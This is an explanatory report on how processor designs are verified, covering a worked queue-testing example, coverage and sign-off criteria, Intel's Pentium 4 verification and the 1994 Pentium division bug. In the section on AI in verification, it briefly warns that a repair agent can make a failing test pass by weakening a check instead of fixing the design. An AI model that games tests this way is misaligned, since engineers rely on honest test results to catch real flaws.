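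### Is verification just inefficient?

Verification might also take so much effort because engineers do it badly. Narayan and Symons of Oracle Labs asked designers, verification engineers, managers and tool vendors what they themselves had done to widen the gap between design and verification. Almost everyone complained about specifications that were late, incomplete or still changing. One person who had worked on a very large chip said changes to its overall plan had added 50% to the verification schedule. Others thought a quicker way to edit code and rerun a test would raise productivity by 20%. Estimates of the difference between the best and worst engineers of equal experience ranged from twofold to tenfold.

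Some also admitted to running checks that almost never found anything. An engineer who drops such a check risks being blamed if a flaw gets through, and gains little from saving the company's time. Engineers in that position will keep running checks that are no longer worth the company's time.

These accounts are plausible, but Narayan and Symons say their sample was not scientific and they have no hard data on how much each problem contributes. Waste could explain why verification takes a large share of the effort, but it could explain why that share grew only if waste increased faster in verification than in design, which nobody in the interviews measured. Some of the waste may also result from complexity, since a complicated chip is harder to specify correctly at the start.

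Poor automation is a better-supported explanation. According to the 2001 roadmap, engineers at the time usually simulated an ad hoc selection of inputs and patched whatever flaws they noticed. Yet verification tools had already improved a lot. Darringer and colleagues report that, because of an equivalence checker, IBM's engineers didn't have to check the 3081's logic again at gate level. Special hardware later ran a model of a multiprocessor machine at 250 to 1,000 ticks a second, compared with one tick every two seconds for software on a mainframe. IBM used the extra speed to test larger systems.

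Running tests was therefore easier to automate than deciding what the chip should do or working out why a test had failed. AI tools may change this, and debugging is already one of their main uses. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of survey participants report using AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% say it is broadly integrated into the work.

On this evidence, uneven automation was a large part of why verification's share grew. Waste probably raised it further, though by how much is unknown.

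### Preventing flaws instead of finding them

One of the 2001 roadmap's rules for design was to "replace verification by prevention", and its examples are electrical. When wires run close together, a signal on one can delay a signal on another. Engineers can analyse every pair of wires after the layout is finished, or follow rules from the start that limit how sharply signals change and require amplifiers along long wires. Following the rules makes the chip somewhat larger and slower, but leaves fewer problems to find later.

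Engineers can apply the same idea to logic by writing less of it by hand. Baumgartner observes that flaws per line of code have stayed roughly constant across chip generations, so shorter code should contain fewer flaws. IBM's optimised floating-point unit, the circuit that calculates with fractional numbers, took 15,000 lines, while a plain description of the same arithmetic took 500. If software could produce the optimised version from the plain one and prove that the two match, engineers could do most of their checking on the 500 lines.

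Synthesis tools were not good enough for that in 2008. Designers of the fastest chips got their speed by optimising across several blocks at once, often by hand, and a description that hid those details could lead to a chip that was too slow or used too much power. The 2001 roadmap also predicted that designs made for easy verification would lose some performance. Many simpler changes need no new tools. Narayan and Symons's interviewees wanted designers to reuse existing interfaces, document their code and stop adding complexity to save a few gates. But the designer who saves the gates gets credit for a smaller circuit, while someone else has to verify it. In 2021, Foster was still calling for a new philosophy of chip design based on preventing bugs.

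## How does a verification team find bugs and decide that it is done?

Verification engineers find bugs by repeating a cycle. They list what the design must do, write tests for it, run the tests in simulation and measure which situations the tests covered. When a test fails, they work out why, a designer corrects the code, and they run the tests again. Nobody can try every input, so the team has to decide how much testing is enough.

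### From specification to testbench

The team first turns the specification into a verification plan. *Signoff Criteria for Verification by Thinking Ahead* (Chattar, 2020) describes how engineers at the processor company Arm trace each requirement from the product specification to the verification plan, and then to a report of what the tests covered. The report shows any requirement that nobody has tested.

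OpenTitan is an open-source project that designs a security chip used in Chromebooks. Its *Signoff Checklist* requires engineers to tie every planned test to a feature of the design and list the situations the tests have to reach. The block's designer, one or two other verification engineers, a software engineer, the chip's architect and a security architect then review the plan. They look especially at tests of errors, security leaks, power use and heavy load. If they don't notice that the plan omits a requirement, probably nobody will write a test for it later.

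Next the engineers build the testbench, which often checks the design's outputs against a reference model, a separate program that calculates what the design should do. The model can be much simpler than the design because it doesn't have to be fast or fit on silicon. Someone other than the designer should write it from the specification, so that it doesn't repeat the designer's misreadings.

### Testing a queue with eight places

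A queue is a small example of a block to verify. It holds items until another part of the chip is ready for them, and it releases them in the order they arrived. Suppose this one has eight places. In each clock tick the surrounding circuits can ask it to add an item, to remove one, to do both or to do neither. Its specification might read:

| Queue before the tick | Neither | Add only | Remove only | Add and remove |
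|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No change | Store the item | Ignore | Store the item, ignore the removal |
| 1 to 7 items | No change | Store the item | Release the oldest item | Do both |
| Full | No change | Ignore | Release the oldest item | Do both |

The queue can hold zero to eight items, and it can receive four kinds of request at each of those nine levels, so the engineer has 36 situations to cover. Many queues use their storage cells in rotation. If the engineer also wants to see each situation with each of the eight cells next in line, there are 288 situations to cover.

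Suppose the designer has made one mistake. When the queue is full and both requests arrive together, the queue releases the oldest item but loses the new one.

The engineer will probably start with constrained-random simulation, in which software picks inputs at random from those the rules allow, with probabilities the engineer sets. The rules for a queue are simple, but a processor's inputs are whole programs, and Design & Reuse's *Strategies for verifying microprocessors* points out that the software must not generate programs that break the processor's programming rules.

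Suppose the test asks the queue to add an item with probability 1/4 and to remove one with probability 3/4, perhaps because the engineer copied the traffic expected in normal use. The queue grows only when an add arrives without a removal, and shrinks only in the opposite case:

probability of growing = 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

probability of shrinking = 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16

A queue that holds between one and seven items is therefore nine times as likely to shrink as to grow. Over a long run, it holds two items a ninth as often as one, three a ninth as often as two, and so on. It is full in only about one tick in 16 million. The designer's mistake shows up only when both requests arrive while the queue is full. Both arrive in 3/16 of ticks, so the mistake shows up about once in 86 million ticks. A team that runs a million ticks of this test every night would see it about four times a year.

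The engineer can solve the problem by swapping the probabilities for part of the run. The queue then fills in about 15 ticks and stays full almost 90% of the time, and the faulty case comes up about once every six ticks.

The engineer could also write a directed test, which is a fixed sequence of inputs aimed at one situation. Here, it would add eight items, ask for both operations on the ninth tick, then empty the queue and compare the contents with the reference model. A directed test is fast and certain to hit the case, but somebody has to think of the case first. Random tests sometimes produce combinations that nobody thought of, so teams use both kinds.

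### What coverage measures

The engineer needs a measure of coverage to find out that the first random test was missing something. Simulation software can automatically record code coverage, which includes which lines of the design ran, which way each decision went, and whether each signal changed from 0 to 1 and back. Functional coverage records whether the tests reached the situations that engineers listed in the plan, such as the 36 for the queue.

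Teams want both code coverage and functional coverage because code coverage can miss combinations of conditions. In the queue example, the code that handles a full queue may have run at one time and the code that handles a double request at another, so every line counts as covered even though the two conditions never occurred together. The functional coverage report would show zero occurrences of a double request on a full queue, and the engineer would know which probabilities to change.

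### Nightly runs, debugging and emulation

OpenTitan recommends running every random test each night, initially with 100 different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes all the random choices in a run, so an engineer can repeat a failing run exactly. The runs should finish overnight so that engineers can sort through the failures in the morning. OpenTitan's *Available Data* page links to a public dashboard that shows the number of tests for each block, the share that passed and the code coverage.

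An engineer debugs by working backward from a failed check. In the queue, the lost item would have been last in line, so the outputs stay correct until the seven items ahead of it have left. The engineer has to search back through at least eight ticks of signals to find when it was lost. In a large design, the search may cover thousands of ticks. Semiconductor Engineering describes a constant back-and-forth in which designers rewrite code and verification engineers rerun the tests.

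The team reruns old tests as well as the failed one because a correction can break something that used to work. Teams also add tests as they learn. When someone finds a flaw outside simulation, such as by running the design on a reprogrammable chip, OpenTitan's engineers have to reproduce it in simulation before they close the bug report.

Teams use emulation once the design is complete enough to run real software. Intel emulated its first Pentium processor at 300,000 ticks a second before it had a physical chip. According to slides by Koe, engineers started all the major operating systems on the emulated processor, ran dozens of applications, and found several flaws in the processor as well as incompatibilities with operating systems. He credits the work with bringing volume production forward by a few months. At 300,000 ticks a second, the 238 billion ticks that Intel later simulated for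 the Pentium 4 would have taken about nine days, though the first Pentium was a much simpler chip.

### How Intel verified the Pentium 4

The 10 people who started the Pentium 4 verification team had worked on Intel's Pentium Pro. Bentley writes that recruiting the rest of the team took a quarter of their effort at one stage, and they also had to train the new graduates they hired. Intel kept benefiting from this because the same people later used what they had learned to track down flaws and slow paths in the silicon.

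The team divided the processor into six sections and built a separate testbench for each, plus one for the microcode. The processor splits instructions into smaller steps and reorders them, so a test program gives an engineer little control over what happens deep inside the chip. Bentley compares trying to control it this way to "pushing on a piece of string". The section testbenches fed inputs directly to the circuits, so the engineers could create the situations they wanted.

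They could also start testing early. Engineers needed more than six months to assemble a mostly working model of the whole chip, and meanwhile they tested each section as its code arrived. Later, every change the designers made had to pass the section tests before it went into the whole-chip model. When a new feature first entered that model, one verification engineer took charge of it and worked with the designers on experimental copies of the model until the feature was stable enough for everyone else.

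The team wrote more than 12,000 new tests for the whole chip, covering the instructions and other features that programmers can use. Earlier projects had inherited their tests from older processors, with little documentation and no record of what the tests covered. Intel also ran the inherited tests near the end, and they found no important bugs.

A group of up to five people worked only on the power-saving logic, which stopped the clock in idle parts of the chip. The logic did so under about 350 conditions, and each could have introduced an error, for instance if a stopped unit sent data late to its neighbour. The group ran the same tests with the feature on and off and compared the results at each clock tick. It reported over 200 flaws, including cases where the chip worked but failed to save power. The feature worked on the first chips manufactured and saved about 20 watts in typical use.

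Bentley divides the 7,855 logic flaws on file at tape-out by the method that found them. (The total leaves out the many flaws in the section testbenches themselves.)

| How engineers found the flaw | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating one section | 3,411 | 43% |
| Simulating the whole chip | 2,398 | 31% |
| Reading the code | 1,554 | 20% |
| Proofs, equivalence checking and minor categories | 492 | 6% |

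Simulating single sections probably did well partly because it began first and caught the easy flaws. Reading the code did well for a method that needs no simulation, though Bentley doesn't say how many hours went into each method. People outside the verification team, presumably mostly designers, found nearly 3,000 of the flaws.

The Pentium 4's total was about three and a half times the Pentium Pro's. Schubert's *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* gives 800 flaws for the first Pentium and 2,240 for the Pentium Pro, with a guess of 25,000 for the Pentium 4's successor. Each design was more complex than the last, but a team that looks harder will also find more flaws, and the totals alone don't show how much of the increase came from each.

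Carelessness and miscommunication were the largest causes of bugs in Intel's study, as described earlier. Mistakes in the plan of the processor's internal organisation and changes to the logic came next, at 9.3% each. The logic changes caused bugs when a designer altered something, usually to fix a flaw or speed up a slow path, and overlooked an effect elsewhere. Special cases that designers had implemented wrongly caused 8%, power-saving logic 5.7%, and missing or poor documentation 4.4%. Another 2.8% came from faulty assertions, which are checks written into the design code. These assertions were either wrong from the start or became wrong when the design changed.

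Intel wanted its first silicon to be able to start operating systems and run applications, and according to Bentley it worked well. Some flaws still reached customers. Intel (2008) kept a public list of the Pentium 4's errata. The first edition, from November 2000, evidently had 40 entries, since the next month's additions began at number 41. By June 2006 the list had reached 104. About 80 of these applied to the earliest version of the chip listed, and Intel had no plans to fix 36 of those. Many involved features for debugging or for reporting hardware errors, which most users would never notice. Others were more serious, such as a block-copying instruction that could corrupt data when the source and destination overlapped.

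Those 80 or so flaws equal about 1% of the number Intel found before tape-out. The comparison leaves out flaws that engineers found in the silicon before the chip went on sale, so it doesn't show that the team caught 99% of all flaws before tape-out.

### Deciding to stop

Bentley's team wrote its tape-out criteria more than a year in advance, because Intel had learned not to leave this until the date was close. A team that is already late will be tempted to choose criteria it can meet. To judge roughly whether the design was ready, Bentley's team considered together how many clock cycles it had simulated, how much new coverage it was gaining and how many bugs it was finding.

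OpenTitan's criteria become stricter as a block matures. These are the main ones for simulation at the last two stages:

| Measure | Second stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | 90% | 100% |
| Functional coverage | 70% | 100% |
| Nightly random runs that pass | 90% | 100%, for at least a week |
| Known flaws | Serious ones closed, causes of the rest understood | All closed |

Sign-off is the formal decision that the criteria have been met. No criterion proves that the design is correct, and each can mislead in a different way.

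Full coverage shows that the tests produced certain situations, but not that anyone checked the results properly. Suppose the testbench for the queue checks only that the queue never holds more than eight items. The tests can reach all 36 situations, and the report will show 100%, even though the queue still loses items.

Some teams test whether their checks are adequate by planting errors in the design, a technique called mutation testing. If an engineer makes the queue lose an item and every test still passes, the checks are inadequate. Blackmore (2020) lists the ability to detect planted errors as part of sign-off at the German chipmaker Infineon. The AI-chip company Graphcore was less strict. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (Wood, 2020) reproduces its sign-off form, on which engineers had to say whether they had reached 100% functional coverage and whether they had run mutation testing.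 The form marked mutation testing as "not gating", so a block could pass without it.

Coverage also depends on which situations are listed. An engineer can reach 100% by listing only easy ones or by excluding hard ones as impossible, so OpenTitan asks reviewers to examine the exclusions. Intel taped out the Pentium 4 with lower percentages on much longer lists. Its simulations had produced almost 90% of nearly 2.5 million conditions inside single units and 75% of more than 250,000 conditions between units, but roughly 300,000 listed conditions had never occurred in simulation.

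Measuring coverage still helped Intel find bugs. When the team checked how much of the microcode the 12,000 new tests had exercised, it found that they had covered less than 10% of the possible paths. The engineers who wrote the tests had arranged the computer's memory to avoid certain slow operations, which made sense on a model that ran at three ticks a second. The team changed the tests to include those operations and found several flaws in previously untested logic.

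A falling rate of new flaws is limited evidence that few remain, because the existing tests may have already found all the flaws they can. The first random test of the queue, for example, could run for weeks without a failure. If the team ran it for a million ticks a night and stopped after a week without failures, the chance of missing the designer's mistake would be over 90%. A clean week is good evidence against flaws that the tests trigger often, but almost no evidence against flaws that they rarely or never trigger.

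People also change their behaviour when managers watch the bug count. Clemson University's *The Pentium Chronicles* is a set of study questions on a book about the Pentium Pro project by Bob Colwell, who led the chip's architects. The questions include how measuring bugs can lead a team to undercount them, and why senior managers might not want engineers to add tests as they learn more about a design. The page also quotes a story from the makers of a tool that looks for errors in software. A customer had fixed about half of the 2,400 errors the tool reported, then installed a better version, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious, although the customer's software had presumably improved.

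A review of open bugs covers only the flaws that somebody has found and filed, and it depends on how the team ranks them. OpenTitan lets a block reach the second stage with minor flaws still open, so someone under pressure could get a block through by calling a serious flaw minor. But requiring the team to fix everything is also risky, because fixes can introduce new flaws. Changes to the logic caused nearly a tenth of the Pentium 4 flaws in Intel's study, and close to tape-out the team has little time to find new ones. Sometimes it is better to leave a harmless flaw alone and publish it as an erratum.

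Each measure can mislead in a different way, so teams learn more by combining them. A falling bug rate is better evidence that the design works if coverage is still rising, because the tests are reaching new situations and exposing fewer bugs. If coverage has stopped rising, the team may have run out of ideas for new tests.

### Who checks, and who can delay a tape-out

A verification team can be separate from the design team and still work near it. Intel housed the Pentium 4's designers and verification engineers close together, and validation manager Blair Milburn said nobody was more than one floor away from anyone else (Costlow, 2000, *Comms held Pentium 4 team together*). This probably helped, since miscommunication caused so many of the flaws.

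The bug database helps keep the roles apart. An entry usually begins as a sighting, when someone sees a test fail, and becomes a confirmed bug once an engineer has shown that the design is at fault. According to the Clemson questions, Colwell thinks designers should not be allowed to declare a bug fixed. A designer may have corrected only the one case the test hit, and has an incentive to close the entry.

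It is less clear who has the authority to hold back a tape-out. At Intel, the development team wrote and reviewed the criteria itself, but senior executives took a close interest. Costlow reports that presentations to them became more frequent in the last year before tape-out, and that managers wanted written reports twice a week at first and twice a day by the end. OpenTitan spreads the decision among several people. An independent designer reviews the code, and a technical steering committee must approve any exceptions to certain automatic checks. A verification engineer in such a system can refuse to mark an item as complete, which forces someone more senior to accept the risk openly.

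At Graphcore, verification engineers filled in the sign-off forms for their own work before a review. Wood designed this process for able but inexperienced engineers, and he asks whether senior colleagues read and understand every line of their code. His title is the Latin for "who watches the watchmen?", and on his first slide he tentatively suggests that they watch themselves.

Verification engineers have often had lower standing than designers. Bartley and Chakravarthi reported in *Shortage of Verification Resources in the Semiconductor industry* (2012) that people in the industry thought design was harder and that it paid better, so graduates preferred it. The two, who worked for a firm that did outsourced verification, added that most chip companies kept design in-house and hired outside firms for verification. Patra, of Intel, wrote in *On the cusp of a validation wall* (2007) that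 nobody notices verification when it goes well and that very few graduates had formal training in it. This lack of training would explain why Intel had to train its own recruits a decade earlier.

Low standing can affect how well a verification team checks a chip, because much of its job is telling designers that they are wrong and managers that the chip is not ready. When Colwell once pressed Bentley about the number of bugs, Bentley reminded him that the people who find bugs "don't put the bugs in".

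The work also continues after tape-out. According to Patra, many verification engineers move on to testing the first silicon, known as post-silicon validation, and staffing for this work was growing quickly. Intel had one person in post-silicon validation for every five designers in 2002 and one for every three in 2005.

### AI in verification work

In Siemens's 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants reported using AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated into their work. Siemens counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so participants who reported using AI were not necessarily using language models. Many participants worked on processor and AI-chip projects, and they may have adopted AI earlier than other engineers.

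The most common uses were finding the causes of failures, writing testbenches and tests, and analysing coverage. *Accelerating Functional Verification with Machine Learning* (2025) points out that verification produces plenty of data for software to learn from, including signal recordings, test results, coverage tables and logs. Its research questions include whether predictions from such data could shorten simulation or improve the choice of tests. In the queue example, such a program might detect that the queue was never full and raise the probability of adding items, so that an engineer would not have to read the report first.

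Debugging is an obvious use for AI agents. RISC-V International's *How We’re Using AI to Streamline RISC-V Regression Debugging* (2026) describes an agent that tries to diagnose and repair failures in nightly runs. Its developers say that a small design change can make thousands of tests fail, and that without the agent engineers have to analyse each failure by hand. Many of these failures presumably share a cause, so even a tool that only grouped them correctly would save time. An agent that also repairs failures is riskier, because it can make a test pass by weakening a check instead of correcting the design.

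The benefits of AI that participants in the Siemens survey reported most often were higher productivity and faster debugging. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting enough good data, and trusting or understanding the results, rather than cost.

Whether engineers can trust the checks matters most when AI writes them. If a company uses the same model to write a block and its reference model, the same misreading of the specification could end up in both, and tests that compare them would miss it. Engineers can reduce this risk by writing the reference model themselves, or at least reviewing it against the specification and planting errors in the design to see whether the tests catch them.

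## What did the Pentium division bug change?

In late 1994 the public learned that Intel's newest processor, the Pentium, occasionally gave wrong answers when it divided. Intel offered to replace the chips and took a $475 million charge. The bug pushed Intel to prove its arithmetic circuits correct. Chip companies had already been spending more and more on simulation and emulation for years, although engineers often describe the bug as the beginning of modern chip verification.

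### How the Pentium divided

The Pentium divided numbers much as people do long division on paper. At each step it chose one digit of the answer, multiplied the divisor by that digit, and subtracted the result from the remainder (what was left of the dividend). It worked in base 4, where each digit is worth two bits, so it needed half as many steps as the older Intel 486.

Choosing the digit is the hard part. On paper, people guess the digit and try another if it's wrong. The Pentium used a method called SRT, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, which allows negative digits. In decimal, for example, if a first digit of 3 is slightly too large, the next can be −1, since 30 − 1 is 29. The Pentium's digits could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Because a guess only had to be roughly right, the chip could look it up in a table using only the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor.

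Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, writes each step as

next remainder = 4 × (remainder − digit × divisor)

The remainder must never exceed 8/3 of the divisor, because the remaining digits can add up to at most 8/3 (2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …). If the remainder exceeds that limit, later digits can't correct the answer.

The table had 2,048 cells, one for each combination of 16 ranges of divisor and 128 ranges of remainder. Intel put 0 in the cells it expected the chip never to use. Shirriff's *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the transistors visible under a microscope. Sixteen cells along the table's upper edge held 0 when they should have held 2.

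### A division that goes wrong

Tim Coe, who designed arithmetic circuits at another company, worked out the Pentium's method from the wrong answers that people had published. Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, also used his model to predict a much larger error, which real chips then confirmed:

4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.333820449… (correct)

4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.333739068… (flawed Pentium)

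The chip first scales both numbers by powers of two so that they lie between 1 and 2. The dividend becomes 1.000365 and the divisor 1.4999995. Edelman's formula then gives these steps:

| Step | Remainder | Correct digit | Flawed Pentium's digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 7 | from −1.999 to −0.504 | −1 each time | −1 each time |
| 8 | 3.986 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.943 | 2 | 0 |

At the ninth step, a correct chip subtracts twice the divisor from 3.943 and multiplies the result by 4, which gives 3.771. The flawed chip read a 0 from the table, so it subtracted nothing and got 4 × 3.943 = 15.77. Its register could hold only numbers from −8 to 8, so the value wrapped around to 15.77 − 16 = −0.23. The chip continued the division from that value without reporting an error.

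*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) shows that in cases like this one, the bug has the same effect as subtracting 4 from the remainder. At the ninth digit, this lowers the scaled answer by 4/1.5 × 1/4⁸, or about 0.0000407. Undoing the scaling doubles the loss to 0.0000814, the difference between the two answers above.

### Why only five of the sixteen cells mattered

At step 8 the remainder was 3.986, which belongs in the same faulty cell as 3.943, but the chip read the cell below and got the right digit. To save time, the Pentium kept each remainder as two numbers that it had not yet added together, and it added only their leading bits for the lookup. Dropping the other bits could make the remainder look smaller than it was, so the chip sometimes read one cell too low. At step 9 it read the proper cell and got the 0.

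The same shortcut had led the chip toward the faulty cell. At step 7, digits of 0 and −1 would both have worked. A lookup with all the bits would have chosen 0, which would have kept the remainder well away from the table's upper edge. Shirriff found by simulation that, without the shortcut, the chip would never have reached any of the 16 cells, because the table happened to favour the larger digit where two were valid. With the shortcut, the chip could reach five of them in rare cases.

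That path explains why errors were so rare. Coe and Ping Tak Tang proved that an error can occur only if the divisor starts with one of five bit patterns followed by at least six ones. They also proved that no error can occur before the ninth step, as Deley recounts in *The Pentium Division Flaw*. The divisor 3,145,727 meets the first condition because in binary it is 10 followed by twenty ones.

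People still disagree about how the zeros got there. Intel said that a script left out some entries when it copied the table into the chip. Shirriff doubts this because the 16 cells match the pattern that a particular mathematical mistake would produce. Designers had to lower some of the boundaries between regions of the table by one cell to allow for the shortcut, and Intel seems to have lowered the top boundary too, by mistake. Pratt had suspected this in 1995. Colwell, the Pentium Pro architect, gave a third explanation, that engineers had relied on a faulty proof to shrink the 486's table, but the 486 divided by a different method and had no such table.

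### Why testing missed it

About one random division in nine billion goes wrong. The number of trials *n* that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure satisfies

1 − (1 − 1/9,000,000,000)ⁿ = 0.95

which gives about 27 billion trials. Each division took the Pentium about 39 clock ticks, so the test needs roughly a trillion ticks. Intel's emulator, at 300,000 ticks a second, would have needed 41 days of nothing but division. Engineers did emulate trillions of ticks, according to Intel's *Pre-Silicon Validation of Pentium*, but with the aim of running operating systems and applications. Software simulation ran at tens of ticks a second. At 50 a second, one computer would have taken more than 600 years.

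Once Intel had physical chips, though, random testing was feasible. By Pratt's figures, a Pentium could do 27 billion divisions in under four hours. Engineers would also have needed correct answers to compare with, perhaps from a 486. A simple test could therefore have found the flaw, but apparently nobody ran one for long enough before the Pentium went on sale.

A test aimed at vulnerable divisors would have been far quicker. Coe estimated that division by numbers just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 fails about once in 200,000 times, according to Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (1994). At that rate, 600,000 trials give a 95% chance of a failure, and the emulator could have run them in under a minute and a half. For this reason, a test program by William Kahan, a specialist in computer arithmetic, concentrates on the boundaries between regions of the table, as Edelman points out.

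Pratt observes that an engineer who believes the chip can never use a cell in the division table has no reason to test it. Random inputs at least don't depend on that belief. The Pentium also had a built-in circuit for checking the table on each manufactured chip. If Shirriff is right about the cause, this circuit could not catch the bug, because it compared the table with the values Intel intended, and those values were wrong.

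### Would a proof have caught it?

A simple check of the table could have exposed the error. The cell in the example covers divisors from 1.4375 to 1.5 and remainders of at least 3.875. If the digit is 0, the next remainder is at least 4 × 3.875 = 15.5, which exceeds the limit of 8/3 × 1.5 = 4, so 0 cannot be right. A program could run this check on all 2,048 cells almost instantly.

Many of those cells really are unreachable, so their contents don't matter. A checker that ignores this will report faults in a correct table, as Edelman warns. If engineers suppress these reports by listing the cells they believe to be unreachable, they may list the faulty ones. A useful proof has to establish which cells the chip can reach, taking the lookup shortcut into account. It also has to cover the circuit, because a proof about the intended table would have missed a copying error of the kind Intel described.

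Pratt thought a proof checked only by hand could do more harm than good, because people who feel reassured by it see less need for a machine-checked one.

Intel corrected the table by putting 2 in all the unused cells, rather than filling in only five, so it no longer mattered whether the chip could reach them. The new table also had a simpler shape and needed 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112. If Intel had used this design from the start, it would have avoided the bug and had a smaller circuit.

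### From discovery to recall

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). On 4 October 1994 he noticed that a Pentium and a 486 gave different results. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes how he traced the error to the calculation of 1/824,633,702,441, then ruled out his programming tools and the computer's other circuits. He also tried the calculation on a display model in an office supply shop.

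Nicely called Intel's support line on 24 October. Six days later he still had no explanation, so he emailed about a dozen writers and magazines. *Electronic Engineering Times* reported the flaw on 7 November, and CNN covered it later that month.

Intel had already found the flaw in May or June, apparently while testing a similar circuit for the Pentium Pro. It had prepared a corrected version without telling customers, and had not told its support staff to look out for complaints. Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million flawed chips by December.

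On 30 November Intel released a 31-page study, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994), and on 12 December IBM Research (1994) published a very different estimate. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers the same day. The two companies' figures for a spreadsheet user were:

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division fails | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
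| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

IBM's estimate of how often a division fails was 90 times Intel's, and its estimate of how many divisions a user does each day was 4,200 times Intel's. IBM had reason to assume a higher failure rate, because people don't divide random numbers. For example, a computer that calculates 4.1 − 1.1 in binary gets a number slightly less than 3, which has the long string of ones that can trigger the flaw. IBM's figure for daily divisions is much harder to defend. As Gwennap noted, recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, so a user would need millions of different numbers a day to reach that figure. IBM also had a commercial interest in a high estimate, because it sold a competing processor, the PowerPC.

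Nicely thought Intel's estimate was the more realistic one, if a bit optimistic. About a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without anyone else reporting the problem. Nicely later left flawed chips in two public computers for five years and offered a reward to anyone who found an error the flaw had caused in ordinary use, and nobody collected it. But some users had reason to worry. By Gwennap's figures, an engineer whose programs did 100 million divisions a day could expect a wrong result about every three months.

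At first Intel tried to limit replacements to customers who needed accurate division. On 20 December it offered a new chip to everyone, and on 17 January 1995 it announced the $475 million charge. Gerth (2001) explains in *Verification as if your life depends on it*, a talk from inside Intel, that the charge covered inventory write-downs as well as replacements. On his slide, he also blames "lousy crisis management".

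### Why Intel paid

Customers and the press forced Intel to recall the chip, and IBM's halt to shipments added to the pressure. No court ordered the recall. Some customers sued, but to win they would have had to show that a wrong answer had caused them a significant loss, and that would have been difficult.

Owners could not repair the chip because the table was part of the silicon and the Pentium's microcode was fixed at the factory. Programmers could avoid the flaw by checking for risky divisors and multiplying both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which leaves the answer unchanged. But this helped only people who obtained new versions of their programs.

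Anyone with a spreadsheet could also reproduce the flaw every time by typing in Coe's example, and Pentium engineer Ken Shoemaker thought this explained much of the outcry. An earlier Intel chip, the 386, had sometimes multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly, but only at certain temperatures, voltages and speeds. Intel labelled the bad chips for 16-bit software and sold them, and the matter was soon forgotten. By 1994 Intel was advertising the Pentium heavily to the public, so it had a brand to protect.

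Just before the recall, Gwennap guessed that the limited replacement programme would cost less than $10 million and that replacing every chip would cost more than $1 billion. The final charge was less than half the larger figure, presumably because Intel expected many owners not to request a replacement. Even so, the cost depended far more on Intel's replacement policy than on how often the chip made division errors.

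### What Intel and AMD did next

In 1995, Intel published a list of the Pentium's 21 known flaws, including the division bug. Trade journalists had been asking for such lists for more than five years. Intel had built changeable microcode into the Pentium Pro, which went on sale in 1995, to help engineers debug and test the chip. According to Shirriff, the division bug made Intel realise that it could also use this feature to correct chips after sale.

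The recall had its largest technical effect on proofs of arithmetic circuits. In *Chips with Confidence*, an account from inside Intel, O'Leary (2016) writes that the company formed a research group for formal verification within its Strategic CAD Labs in early 1995. The group checked parts of the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit in 1995 and 1996 and the complete unit in 1997 and 1998, and Intel has used such proofs in production since 1999. Gerth says that the labs themselves were founded because of the bug, and that nothing gets senior managers' attention better than a loss like this one. By 2001 he was describing floating-point proofs as "mostly routine".

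This work came too late for the Pentium Pro. In 1997 someone found another arithmetic flaw in that chip, in an instruction called FIST that converts fractional numbers to integers. Intel had started its proofs by then but had not yet proved the whole unit correct.

The first proofs at AMD, Intel's main competitor, came soon after the recall, though the timing alone does not show that the recall caused them. In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, submitted in March 1996, Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998) verified that the K5 processor's division method always rounded correctly. This method differed from the Pentium's and built up the answer from four large pieces. The researchers started from a proof written by hand, which they had to expand and modify many times before their software accepted it. They did not prove that the rounding circuit itself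 was correct, and they relied on exhaustive testing for special inputs such as infinities.

AMD's proofs also changed at least one product. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point* reports that Russinoff's analysis of how the K5 calculates square roots led AMD to alter the chip's microcode.

Researchers elsewhere had meanwhile turned to SRT division, the method the Pentium used. Moore and colleagues list proofs about it by Bryant, Clarke, Rueß and various co-workers. Russinoff later proved an SRT divider in an AMD processor correct down to its RTL code. In *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider*, he contrasts this with earlier published work, which covered only the high-level algorithm and so could not have caught a mistake in copying a table.

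### Did the bug create modern verification?

Much of the change credited to the bug was already under way. IBM had relied on simulation for the 3081 more than a decade earlier, and Intel had emulated the Pentium itself on a large scale. The surveys show verification teams growing fastest between 2007 and 2014, too long after the 1994 recall for it to be the obvious cause.

Work on formal proofs also began before the bug. The British company INMOS had used formal methods on the microcode of its T800 processor in the 1980s, and Intel and an industry research consortium had been paying for academic work on formal verification since 1990. That work included symbolic trajectory evaluation, a technique by Bryant and Seger that O'Leary still listed among Intel's main tools in 2016. Seger later joined Intel. The recall seems to have made Intel move this research into its own products more quickly.

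The bug influenced the verification of arithmetic most. *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic*, a talk on Intel's Itanium processors, gives "We don't want another FDIV!" as one reason for focusing on arithmetic (FDIV is the division instruction). The other reason is that an international standard defines the right answer to most calculations. O'Leary notes that for most other parts of a chip, engineers have only English text, diagrams and tables to describe what the design should do, and fear of another recall did not make those easier to turn into statements a computer could prove.

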